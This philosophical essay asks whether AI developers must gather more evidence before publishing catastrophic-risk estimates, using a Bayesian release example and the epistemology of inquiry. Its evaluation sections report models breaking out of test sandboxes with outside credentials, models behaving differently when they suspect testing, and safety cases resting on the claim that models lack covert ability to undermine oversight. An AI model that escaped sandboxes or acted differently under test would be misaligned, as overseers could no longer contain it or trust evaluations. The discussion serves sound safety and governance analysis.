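# Duties of inquiry when estimating catastrophic risk from advanced AI

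## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the evidence behind them

Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, now publish judgements of how likely those models are to contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death, very large-scale economic damage, or a lasting loss of human control. Evaluators, the people and organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, sometimes make such judgements too, as do individual researchers. Any such judgement is an estimate, whether it is given as a number, a range or a word like "low".

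Much of the evidence about an AI model does not exist until somebody runs a test, reads through logs or lets an outsider try to break the model. A developer can therefore reason correctly from all the evidence it has and still announce an estimate that another week of testing would have changed. A duty of inquiry is an obligation to gather further evidence, in addition to the obligation to reason well from the evidence already held. If developers and evaluators have such a duty, it applies equally to those who announce high risks and those who announce low ones.

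### Who gives estimates, and in what form

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates some catastrophic risks in its system cards in words. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations from Claude Mythos 5.2 to be low; until August 2026 it had called this kind of risk "very low". A reader cannot tell from the word alone whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating, but complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for its risk categories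 and then decides by general impression.

Other statements concern what a model might be able to do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the statement on preliminary tests and expert opinion. Less than four weeks later, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the finished model that Astra does reach the critical level.

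"Cannot rule out" means only that the tests so far have not excluded an ability. It gives no probability, and an ability is several steps short of a catastrophe. Developers had used this wording before. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe three leading companies that strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

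Some estimates are personal probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". *‘AI could kill all humans’*, in the Financial Express, reports that this was his own view, not a company figure, and that he called the risk from present models low. These two judgments are compatible because his estimate covers everything that anyone may build in ten years, whereas a rating in a system card covers one existing model.

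Two months later Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a higher estimate for a shorter period. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that misalignment, the failure of AI systems to act as intended, will make normal life impossible within a year. His estimate includes death, enslavement and collateral damage, so it covers a much broader range of outcomes than Hubinger's estimate of extinction.

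These details are easily lost. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period by more than half. Some people who offer numbers also have little faith in them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

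We can also fairly ask different things of different speakers. Hubinger and Christiano are guessing about systems that mostly do not exist and so cannot be tested, whereas a developer with a finished model on its own computers can soon run another test.

### Evaluations, elicitation and safety cases

An evaluation tests a model under set conditions. Some evaluations measure ability. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. Other evaluations measure behaviour. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In most scenarios, the models could finish the task only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39%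 for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

The 89.6% and 3.1% figures are results from artificial settings, not probabilities of catastrophe. Someone still has to judge what such results imply for the real world, and that judgment is usually a matter of opinion. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it evaluated Astra using both automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

Evaluations can also underestimate a model's abilities, because a model can often do more than it did on the first attempt. Testers try to close this gap through elicitation, which includes giving the model better instructions, more computing time, extra tools or further training on the task. They may also remove safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. Bengio and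 colleagues describe the evaluations in developers' safety policies as attempts to bring out a model's full capabilities, so that nobody underestimates the risk. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Tests of behaviour are limited because a model that detects signs of a test may act differently. Both configurations of the 5.2 model expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and research into the model's internal workings.

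A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. Bengio and colleagues found that few AI developers had adopted it by late 2025 and that experts disagreed about whether it suits general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

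The LessWrong forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds that this argument depends heavily on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Many of the later claims use roughly this reasoning: we have seen no sign of this kind of misalignment, and a model could not easily have hidden it from us, so it is probably not there. The post says much of this feels "hand-wavy".

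People can reasonably infer that something is absent because they didn't find it, as when they see an empty fridge and conclude that there is no milk. But not finding something is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it, so the strength of the evidence depends on where people looked and how hard. An example with made-up numbers shows how to calculate how much evidence a search provides.

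### The release example

Suppose that a developer is about to release a new model. The case is invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and it describes no real company or product. The model is one of two kinds. If it is dangerous, there is a 5% chance that it brings about a catastrophe in its first year. If it is harmless, there is no chance. On the evidence it holds, the developer thinks it 2% likely that the model is dangerous, so its estimate of catastrophe is

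0.02 × 5% = 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

The developer could also run a test that it has not run. The test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the developer should assign to "dangerous" after seeing the result. The rule takes all the ways in which the result could have come about and asks what share of them involves a dangerous model. A flag can come from a dangerous model (0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016) or from a harmless one (0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098). Together these make 0.114, which is the overall chance of a flag. So

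P(dangerous, given a flag) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%.

Multiplying by 5% gives a new estimate of about 0.70%, seven times the old one. Even after a flag, the model is probably harmless, because harmless models were much more likely to begin with.

A clear result works the same way. A dangerous model slips through with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, a harmless one passes with probability 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, and the sum is 0.886:

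P(dangerous, given a clear result) = 0.004 / 0.886 ≈ 0.45%.

The estimate falls to about 0.023%, less than a quarter of what it was.

The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is again 0.1%. This always holds when someone updates by Bayes' rule, and it means that the developer cannot know beforehand whether the test will raise or lower its estimate. But the test has an 88.6% chance of giving a clear result, which would lower the estimate. A developer that skips the test will therefore usually have overstated the danger, which is one reason not to treat duties of inquiry as a way to attack optimists.

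The developer announces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, does not run the test, and releases the model. (Whether the test would have been worth its price depends on what the developer would have done with the result.)

### Is 0.1% correct?

People who argue about whether an estimate is correct are often talking about different things.

They may mean that the estimate fits the evidence the developer holds. By that measure 0.1% is exactly right, and 0.70% would be exactly right after a flag, because the developer has calculated correctly. Real estimates can fail to meet even this standard. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.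 METR was criticising the argument, and the risk could still be very low.

They may also mean that the estimate is one of a set that matches observed frequencies. Forecasters call such a set calibrated. For example, if a forecaster's estimates are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain. In the release example, imagine 10,000 models that all look like this one on the current evidence, and suppose that every developer runs the test but releases its model whatever the result.

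| Test result | Models | Of these, dangerous | Catastrophes expected in the first year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,140 | 160 | 8 | 0.70% |
| Clear | 8,860 | 40 | 2 | 0.023% |
| All models | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.1% |

If ten of 10,000 releases lead to catastrophe, developers who skip the test and always estimate the risk at 0.1% are perfectly calibrated. So are developers who run the test and estimate 0.70% or 0.023%, depending on the result. Good calibration therefore doesn't show whether developers ran the test. But only those who ran it know that about a ninth of the models will account for eight of the ten catastrophes.

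No such record is available for the largest disasters. Harford points out that the standard way of checking forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, is not much use when the forecast is the death of everyone. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is involved in a project that tries to get round this by also having AI forecasters predict smaller disasters, starting from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People would survive to check those forecasts, and the smaller disasters may provide some information about the bigger ones.

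Finally, people may mean that the estimate is close to the true chance. In the release example, the true chance is either 5% or zero, so the developer's estimate of 0.1% is wrong in both cases. If the model is dangerous, the estimate is too low by a factor of fifty. Running the test makes the estimate more likely to move towards the true chance but doesn't guarantee it. One dangerous model in five passes the test, and the developer's estimate then drops to 0.023%, further from the true 5%. One harmless model in ten is wrongly flagged. In real cases, nobody knows the true chance, so people can only collect more evidence.

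The developer calculated its estimate correctly, but the figure it gave the public may still have been fifty times too low, and it could have checked the model. It is harder to say whether the developer did anything wrong. Since there is always one more test to run, what was it obliged to look for before giving an estimate? When does an estimate that is correct on the developer's evidence mislead people, who may assume that someone ran the obvious tests? If the model turns out to be dangerous, is reasonable effort a defence?

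## Philosophical arguments about whether there is a duty to look for evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. People have hinted that it may not be seaworthy, and the owner considers an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of it by reasoning that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

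Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but he had no right to believe it on the evidence before him. Clifford claimed that the owner would have been exactly as guilty if the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many more, and that the only difference would be that nobody found him out.

*Epistemic and Moral Obligation Regarding Believing* (1998), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Rochester, draws a distinction that makes that claim easier to accept. A person's objective duty is what she ought to do, and her subjective duty is what she would be blameworthy for failing to do. If the ship is sound, sending it out harms nobody, so perhaps the owner did nothing objectively wrong. But Clifford was talking about blame, and the owner knew and did the same things in both versions. If Clifford is right, the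 developer in the release example cannot defend skipping its test by pointing out later that the model was harmless.

### Believing badly and failing to look

Clifford's shipowner believed something his evidence did not support, and he also failed to have the ship inspected. Clifford treated these two faults as one when he complained that the owner had stifled his doubts instead of earning his belief by patient investigation, but a person can commit either without the other.

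People can look for evidence and then ignore what they find. A shipowner might pay for an inspection, read that the hull is rotten, and persuade himself that the inspector is a pessimist. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), retells a similar case, the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold. They argued for hours against launching, and their managers at first agreed. When NASA officials objected, the managers overruled the engineers, even though they already had the warning they needed, and seven people died.

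Suppose another owner has a six-year-old ship, built at a good yard, that has never needed repairs or drawn complaints. He thinks the ship is very probably sound, and given what he knows, he is right to think so. But he skips an inspection that would have taken two days.

The developer in the release example is in the same position as this last owner. It hasn't broken Clifford's best-known principle, that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence", because it claimed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and its evidence supported exactly that. If it did anything wrong, it was failing to look for more evidence.

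Clifford imagined a shipowner who says he is certain his ship is sound but still has a duty to have it examined before trusting so many lives to it. Clifford agreed that the owner has this duty whatever he believes. But he added that the belief would get in the way, since someone who is already convinced, or would like to be, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. An AI company with a launch date has the same problem, because it has a reason to want to believe its system is safe.

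### Evidentialism

Philosophers call a norm epistemic when it concerns knowledge and well-founded belief rather than morality or self-interest. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on the evidence the believer has. Feldman later proposed the rule that if a person has any attitude towards a claim at some moment, and her evidence at that moment supports the claim, then epistemically she ought to have the attitude her evidence supports. The rule concerns a single moment, and Feldman holds that whether she ought to seek more evidence is a moral or prudential question.

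This is less strange than it may sound. Suppose that the developer skipped the test out of laziness, and on release day someone asks it for an estimate. It has no test result, so it has no grounds for 0.70% or for 0.023%. Nor can it make amends for its laziness by picking a scarier number. The best answer it can give at that moment is still 0.1%. (Some philosophers object that evidence a person should have had can undermine her belief even though she never had it, which they call normative defeat.)

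Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, collect further reasons philosophers have given for leaving the search for evidence out of epistemology. One is that our reasons to search seem to depend on what we care about. Brian Hedden remarks that nobody is rationally required to spend the rest of her life reading Wikipedia, and Stewart Cohen thinks that people who posit such a requirement confuse rationality with curiosity. Another reason is that searching is an action, and on some views epistemic norms apply only to states of mind.

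These arguments don't excuse the shipowner. Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, quotes the criterion that Feldman himself proposed for when to gather more evidence. Having a true belief about the matter has to make a moral or prudential difference, and more evidence has to be likely to improve the chances of getting it right. Even then, it depends on what else one could do with the time. The case of a ship full of emigrants easily meets this criterion, and so does that of an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, provided the available test of the model is any good.

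### Arguments that the duty is epistemic

In *The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence* (1998), Richard Hall and Charles Johnson derived a duty to search from a more basic duty to believe truths. A person can't fulfil that basic duty just by responding sensibly to whatever evidence she comes across, because it can still lead her to a false belief, which further inquiry would often correct. But almost any belief might be false, so she would have to look further into nearly everything she thinks, including the name of her neighbour's dog. Evidentialists also reject the basic duty to believe truths. They think that people ought to follow their evidence, and that someone whose good evidence misleads her has broken no epistemic rule. Flores and Woodard agree that there is an epistemic duty to gather evidence, but they find this argument for it implausibly strong and unlikely to persuade any evidentialist.

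One argument for a duty to look for evidence is that getting more evidence may not differ much from responding to the evidence one has. Even Feldman and Conee concede that no single test settles which evidence a person "has". Suppose a developer has stored a million transcripts of its staff using a new model, and nobody has read them. If the company has the evidence in the transcripts, its risk estimate ought to reflect them, so someone should read them. If it doesn't, some files on its own hard drives are not part of its evidence, and it is hard to see why so much should depend on whether a file counts.

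Effort doesn't distinguish using evidence from gathering it either, because drawing the right conclusion from a mass of data is often harder than typing a question into a search engine. People are also often wrong about what is in their own minds, while knowing that there is a second newspaper they could check. Flores and Woodard accept that there are differences, but they think these are differences of degree, too slight to explain why epistemic norms should apply to what people do with evidence and not to how they get it.

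The positive argument has two premises. The first is that if people have a legitimate practice of criticising one another epistemically for how they do something, there is reason to think that epistemic norms apply to it. The second is that people have such a practice for gathering evidence. So there is reason to think that epistemic norms apply to gathering evidence.

Flores and Woodard's argument depends heavily on what makes a criticism epistemic. They adopt Antti Kauppinen's suggestion that the typical sign is a loss of trust in someone as a source. You may blame a friend for lying without thinking that he is bad at forming beliefs, but if you learn that he never checks anything, you stop relying on what he tells you. They count only "legitimate" criticism, which excludes practices like distrusting what women say, because such practices don't help anyone get at the truth.

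One of their invented examples is Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from a website that pushes fads. The site recommends a spoonful of coconut oil in coffee every day, and Claire believes it without looking anywhere else. In the story, science happens to support the advice, though the site gives no good evidence for it. Another example is Gabe, who announces that there are 10% fewer finance jobs this year. He read the figure in an old magazine at his therapist's office and assumed it was current. Most people who learned this would trust Claire less about food and Gabe less about jobs, even if both claims were true, much as Clifford blamed the shipowner even when the ship was sound.

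An evidentialist may answer that Claire and Gabe are misreading evidence they already have, since everybody knows that waiting-room magazines are old. Flores and Woodard reply with the case of someone who has lived among like-minded sources for so long that she has no idea there are better ones. She has no such evidence to misread, yet people still think she ought to look beyond them. Another possible answer is that the criticism is moral or professional. But neither Gabe nor Claire has a job that requires them to check, and moral and epistemic criticism can point in opposite directions. A gossip, for example, may behave badly and still be an excellent source on the neighbours.

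In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, McWilliams argues that evidentialism itself implies a duty to inquire. Evidentialists already accept a duty to hold beliefs that fit one's evidence and are based on it. When the evidence is complicated, nobody can do that without thinking it through, so the thinking is part of believing well, and sometimes it is also a way of gathering more evidence. McWilliams applies this argument to Feldman, Kevin McCain and Scott Stapleford, the three philosophers who have worked out evidentialism in most detail, all of whom deny that there is an epistemic duty to inquire. McWilliams concludes that, given their own views of what it is to have evidence, each must either accept the argument or end up with an implausible account of justification.

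McWilliams's argument implies a real duty for developers, because the results of testing a modern model are very complicated. A developer must work through the results it has, which might include comparing one evaluation with another or reading transcripts that its testers saved, but it doesn't have to run new tests. The developer in the release example has already thought through its evidence, so it has no further duty under this argument.

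### Friedman's conflict and Falbo's reply

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, asks how norms of inquiry fit with the familiar norms of belief. ("Zetetic", from the Greek for seeking, is her word for whatever has to do with inquiry.) She imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in New York has, and standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count them. To count correctly, she must ignore nearly everything else, including the passers-by, the conversations around her, and the conclusions she could draw from what she already knows.

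She states the norm of inquiry like this: if one wants to figure out the answer to a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. A standard norm of belief is that if one has excellent evidence for something, one may believe it. These look harmless together, but they collide:

- She ought to count windows for the hour, because she wants the answer and there is no other way to get it.
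- She can't both count and form a stream of beliefs about the passers-by.
- If she ought to do one thing, she may not do another that rules it out, so she may not form those beliefs.
- She has excellent evidence for them, so she may form them.

If both norms are epistemic, then epistemic norms conflict in any inquiry that needs concentration. Many philosophers hold a stronger norm, that one *must* believe what one's evidence supports. Under that norm, someone conducting such an inquiry breaks a rule whatever she does.

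Friedman considers several responses to the contradictions. One is to accept them, which she finds difficult. Another is to say that norms of inquiry are not epistemic, but it would be odd if epistemology covered what people should do with information that comes their way and not how they get the information they need. A third is to drop the norm of inquiry, though it is hard to see how anyone could pursue an answer without it. She tentatively prefers to give up the blanket permission to believe whatever the evidence supports. A person could then gain knowledge and still have made an epistemic mistake, for example by learning how many guests the next table had for Thanksgiving when she should have been working out her share of the bill.

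Safety teams face this conflict whenever they plan their time. A team that spends two weeks finding out whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen can't spend those weeks reading the model's logs. But Friedman's norm begins with "if one wants", so it governs how people pursue questions they have already taken up and gives no one a duty to take one up. Clifford's shipowner did not want to know about the condition of his hull, and a developer may likewise prefer not to know what a test would find. The norm doesn't require either of them to investigate, so any duty to do so must come from something else.

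Falbo denies that epistemology can supply a duty to look for evidence. Falbo's immediate target is a view that Palmira defends in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*. Suppose Andrea correctly works out that her dinner cost $45, then hears from a reliable source that she has taken a pill that probably ruins people's arithmetic. Palmira argues that Andrea now has an epistemic duty to check her sum, and that she may not keep her belief while she has that duty, because nobody can coherently treat a question as open and settled at once.

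Falbo thinks this reverses the order of explanation. In Falbo's example, two friends disagree over their shares of a restaurant bill, but before either can check, a fire at the restaurant destroys the bill and nobody has to pay. The friends no longer have any reason to redo the sum, yet neither is justified in still believing their original answer, so a duty to check can't be what took the justification away. People check when they have lost their justification and the answer matters to them, and whether it matters is a practical question.

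A second story bears directly on the argument from criticism. You are dining with a billionaire and have offered to pay the tip. You calculate $87 and she calculates $91. She says that it doesn't matter and hands over her card with a $400 tip, and neither of you ever works out the right figure. It would be absurd to tell her that you no longer trust her because she failed to check, since she had stopped claiming to know the answer. Falbo concludes that people can avoid epistemic criticism by suspending judgement, and that they have no epistemic obligation to investigate.

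Claire could also simply stop having opinions about coconut oil. I think Falbo's point is a good objection to any general duty to find things out. It is a weaker objection to a conditional duty to either look for evidence or not claim to know. Flores and Woodard suggest something close to this conditional duty when they say that taking a stance on a question may itself bring duties to gather evidence, and a developer takes a stance when it publishes a risk estimate.

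### What follows for a developer

A developer might instead suspend judgement. OpenAI did something similar when it said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. A company that says it has no idea how dangerous its model is, and releases it anyway, has made no claim that anyone could call careless. But a moral duty to look for evidence reaches further than an epistemic one here, because the public runs the same risk whether or not the company has formed a view, just as emigrants on a rotten ship are in the same danger whatever its owner believes.

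Even if Feldman and Falbo are right and the obligation belongs to ethics, the developer still has to meet it. But the dispute does affect how other people should respond. If the developer broke an epistemic norm, others should trust its estimates less, perhaps including those for its other models. If it broke a moral norm, they may also demand an apology or compensation, which, as Jessica Brown has argued, nobody expects for a purely intellectual mistake. A developer that releases an untested model and publishes a risk estimate for it is open to both responses.

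An AI company's role is one reason to think that it has a moral duty to look for evidence. Doctors and detectives have to gather evidence because of their jobs, as Flores and Woodard accept, and a company that builds a model, sells it and tells the public how risky it is has taken on a similar job. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on what people generally expect where errors are likely and serious. Emergency rooms tolerate many false alarms to avoid sending a heart-attack patient home, and a driver who gives no thought to what might go wrong can be charged with reckless driving. Douglas argues that scientists should not be exempt from these expectations, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies should be.

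The developer also controls who can look for evidence. If Gabe doesn't check his figure about finance jobs, the people listening to him can, but nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission, just as the emigrants could not examine the hull from the quay. An outside evaluator has a smaller duty because it has less access. Someone who gets an afternoon with a model can be expected to use the time well and to report how short it was.

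Feldman's test is so easy to pass because of the stakes. If the catastrophe in the release example would kill a million people, a 0.1% chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A flag from the test in that example would raise the figure to about 7,000, and a clear result would lower it to about 230.

### Cost, hazard and pointless searches

No one can run every test, so the duty needs limits. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), another Rochester dissertation, proposes some. It keeps Conee and Feldman's account of justification and adds a separate epistemic duty to acquire evidence, which arises only when what a person already knows gives her an interest in the question. The duty covers evidence only if she has good reason to think that she could understand it, that she could get it easily, and that it would have a significant chance of changing her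 mind. The duty is prima facie, meaning that weightier duties can override it.

The test in the release example would meet the condition about changing one's mind, since either result would change the estimate a lot. The word "easily" is harder to apply. It seems right for someone wondering about coconut oil but much too lenient for a company about to expose millions of people to a risk. Such a company shouldn't be excused from running a test because it would have taken ten engineers six weeks. For a developer, it makes more sense to weigh the resources a test requires against the harm it might prevent, and decision theory has a standard method for doing this. The developer should also count the delay, since people can't benefit from a useful model until it is released.

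Some evidence is dangerous to collect. A shipowner could learn a lot about his hull by sailing into a storm. Similarly, testers who train a model further to see how much it could help with a biological weapon may end up with a model that helps with biological weapons. Developers can often reduce the danger by testing more carefully, with better containment and fewer people holding the results. If no version of a test is safe enough, the developer has no duty to run it, but it then has to admit that the question is open and can't treat the missing result as evidence that the model is safe.

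Falbo discusses a case in which further inquiry would be useless. Amelia, a pilot, calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then realizes she is flying so high that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning without her noticing. Redoing the calculation won't help, because any impairment would affect the new calculation too. She should land somewhere closer. A developer is in a similar position if its model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind may add very little, so the duty to run them lapses. But just as Amelia still has to land the plane, a developer that can't find out whether its model is dangerous still has to decide whether it may release it.

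It is also pointless to search when no result would change anything, but a result can matter even if it would not change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer would release the model at 0.70% as readily as at 0.023%. The test would still make a large difference to the figure it publishes, which customers, insurers and regulators might act on. A developer should not be able to escape the duty by deciding in advance to release the model.

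A very cautious developer might find the test pointless for the opposite reason. Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could threaten the whole species. If the catastrophe in the release example were extinction, 0.1% would be ten thousand times that limit, and the estimate after a clear result would still be more than two thousand times the limit. Neither result would permit release, so the developer would need far stronger evidence than this test could provide or would have to keep the model to itself.

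### People who dismiss the risk and people who give high estimates

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described talk of existential risk as fearmongering. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. To set aside a risk to eight billion people, someone would need to be extremely sure that it was remote. Price argues that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to be that sure when leading researchers in the field were saying the opposite. He does not claim that those researchers are right. He also thinks that journals and academies carry extra responsibility because in 2023 AI, unlike the space shuttle, had no institutions for assessing such risks.

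Price thinks the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who dismiss the danger, because their mistake would do much more harm. This is plausible, but it concerns how much evidence each side needs before it may draw its conclusion. It leaves open whether people who warn of the danger also have a duty to look for evidence.

Clifford thought that people have a duty to look for evidence. Straight after the story of the shipowner, he told a second one about an island where agitators publicly accused members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission investigated and found the accused innocent, which the agitators could easily have discovered for themselves if they had tried. Clifford added that the agitators would have been just as much to blame if the accused had been guilty, because they had not made a fair inquiry before they spoke.

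Mistaken alarms about AI also harm people, though fewer of them. They can delay useful medicines or frighten people for no reason, and they make the next warning easier to ignore. How much a person should find out before making a claim depends on the claim. It takes very little evidence to say that a risk deserves investigating, and Price's principle explains why. A figure such as Christiano's 20% within a year is much more definite and needs more evidence. An outsider can't run the companies' tests, but she can read what they have published and ask for what they haven't before she settles on a number.

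## How missing evidence can make a correct estimate misleading

The developer in the release example stated a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which was correct given its evidence, but it had skipped a test that would have changed the figure. The missing result might undermine the developer's justification for its estimate. It might also mislead other people about how much checking the developer did. Either problem can occur without the other. A person can mislead the public with an estimate she is fully justified in believing. She can also make a badly reasoned guess without misleading anyone, as long as she calls it a guess.

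### What someone should have known

Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that people sometimes should have known a fact even though the evidence they had put them in no position to know it. He gives three conditions:

- Another person has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what the subject knows.
- The subject could meet those expectations only by knowing the fact.
- The subject does not know it.

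Goldberg considers the definition uncontroversial and mostly argues that people sometimes meet all three conditions at once. Legitimate expectations can come from general moral and epistemic standards, or from a person's role in a social practice. A patient is entitled to expect a pharmacist to know a drug's side effects, and never having read about them does not excuse the pharmacist. AI developers also have a role that creates legitimate expectations about what they know.

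Goldberg also holds that evidence a person should have had can remove the justification for her belief, which is called normative defeat. In *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, Matheson retells one of Goldberg's examples. Jackie and Jill keep a shopping list on the fridge, and each expects the other to read it before going to the market. Jackie goes without looking. Three days ago the list had only "apples" on it, so she believes they need only apples, but the list now includes milk. Goldberg thinks something is wrong with Jackie's belief as well as with her behaviour.

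His definition, as Matheson quotes it, concerns a belief that Jackie's evidence justifies. Other people are entitled to expect certain things of her that bear on the belief, and she has not done them. If she had, she would have had further evidence, and all her evidence together would not have justified the belief. Under this definition she loses her justification, even though she has noticed nothing.

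Suppose the developer believes that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%, and the public is entitled to expect it to run the test. If the test would have flagged the model, the belief is not justified, because a flag would have raised the developer's estimate to 0.70%. If the test would have come back clear, the estimate would have fallen to 0.023%, and normative defeat does not apply. By the developer's own figures, there is an 11.4% chance that the belief has lost its justification, and nobody can find out whether it has without running the test. This makes normative defeat an awkward standard for a regulator, who can see on release day that the developer skipped the test but not what the result would have been.

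### Objections to normative defeat

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg asks how evidence people haven't obtained interacts with what they have reason to think about it. He argues that a belief can be no more justified than it is on the evidence the believer has, and no more justified than it would have been if she had also obtained the evidence she should have had.

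Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, translates these ceilings into probabilities. On the evidence it holds, the developer should be 98% confident that its model is harmless. If the skipped test would have raised a flag, Goldberg's second ceiling limits that confidence to about 86%. Running the test and seeing the flag should lower the developer's confidence further, but the ceiling was already 86% before the test was run, so, oddly, seeing the result makes no difference. Goldberg could answer that the existence of bad evidence lowers justification part of the way and that obtaining it lowers it the rest of the way, but he would then have to explain how much each step lowers it. He could also stop measuring justification by probability, but his theory would then offer little to people whose beliefs are numerical estimates.

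Benton also doubts that expectations can supply the "should". He imagines a professor who has always sent her referee reports to journals within a week. Editors who know this will reasonably expect the next report within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes longer. Similarly, a developer that has run a certain test before every past release doesn't owe anyone the test merely because people have got used to it. Goldberg means expectations that people are entitled to hold one another to, which differ from predictions, but Benton objects that Goldberg needs to explain what turns a prediction into such an expectation. A published promise to run the test would do that, and the stakes plausibly would too.

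Another of Benton's examples concerns whether defeat can help explain what knowledge is. You are in the pub with Blake when you get a message, which you don't read, from a friend who thinks Blake is at the park. The message doesn't threaten your knowledge that Blake is in the pub, because you can see him. If you had only a note from Blake saying where he was going, the same unread message might well threaten your belief. Whether evidence defeats a belief can therefore depend on whether the believer already has knowledge, and if so, defeat can't help explain what knowledge is. This is a problem for Goldberg's theory, but it gives developers little reason to ignore evidence they haven't examined, because nobody can see that a model is harmless in the way you can see Blake.

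Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, raises a more practical difficulty. Goldberg explains epistemic norms by what people must be able to expect of each other for sharing information and acting together to make sense. For example, two people moving a sofa must rely on each other's beliefs about where it is. But a society may have bad expectations, or none where it needs them. Simion imagines a society that has no practice of sharing information about sexual assault. On Goldberg's account, its members would have no duty to take victims' testimony seriously, and in a society that actively distrusted victims, they might even be permitted to ignore it. But victims' testimony does not become worthless as evidence because a society becomes more sexist.

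The same objection applies to an industry. If AI developers all stopped running an expensive test and their customers stopped expecting it, the test would still reveal as much about the models as before. A standard based on what people expect would reward companies for lowering expectations together.

Simion also argues that expectations can't distinguish between two kinds of failing. Greg, a lazy detective, glances around a crime scene and finds nothing. His colleague Dave finds conclusive evidence that the butler, his friend, is guilty, but refuses to believe it. Both fall short of what the people who rely on them expect, but only Dave has resisted evidence he had. The developer in the release example is like Greg.

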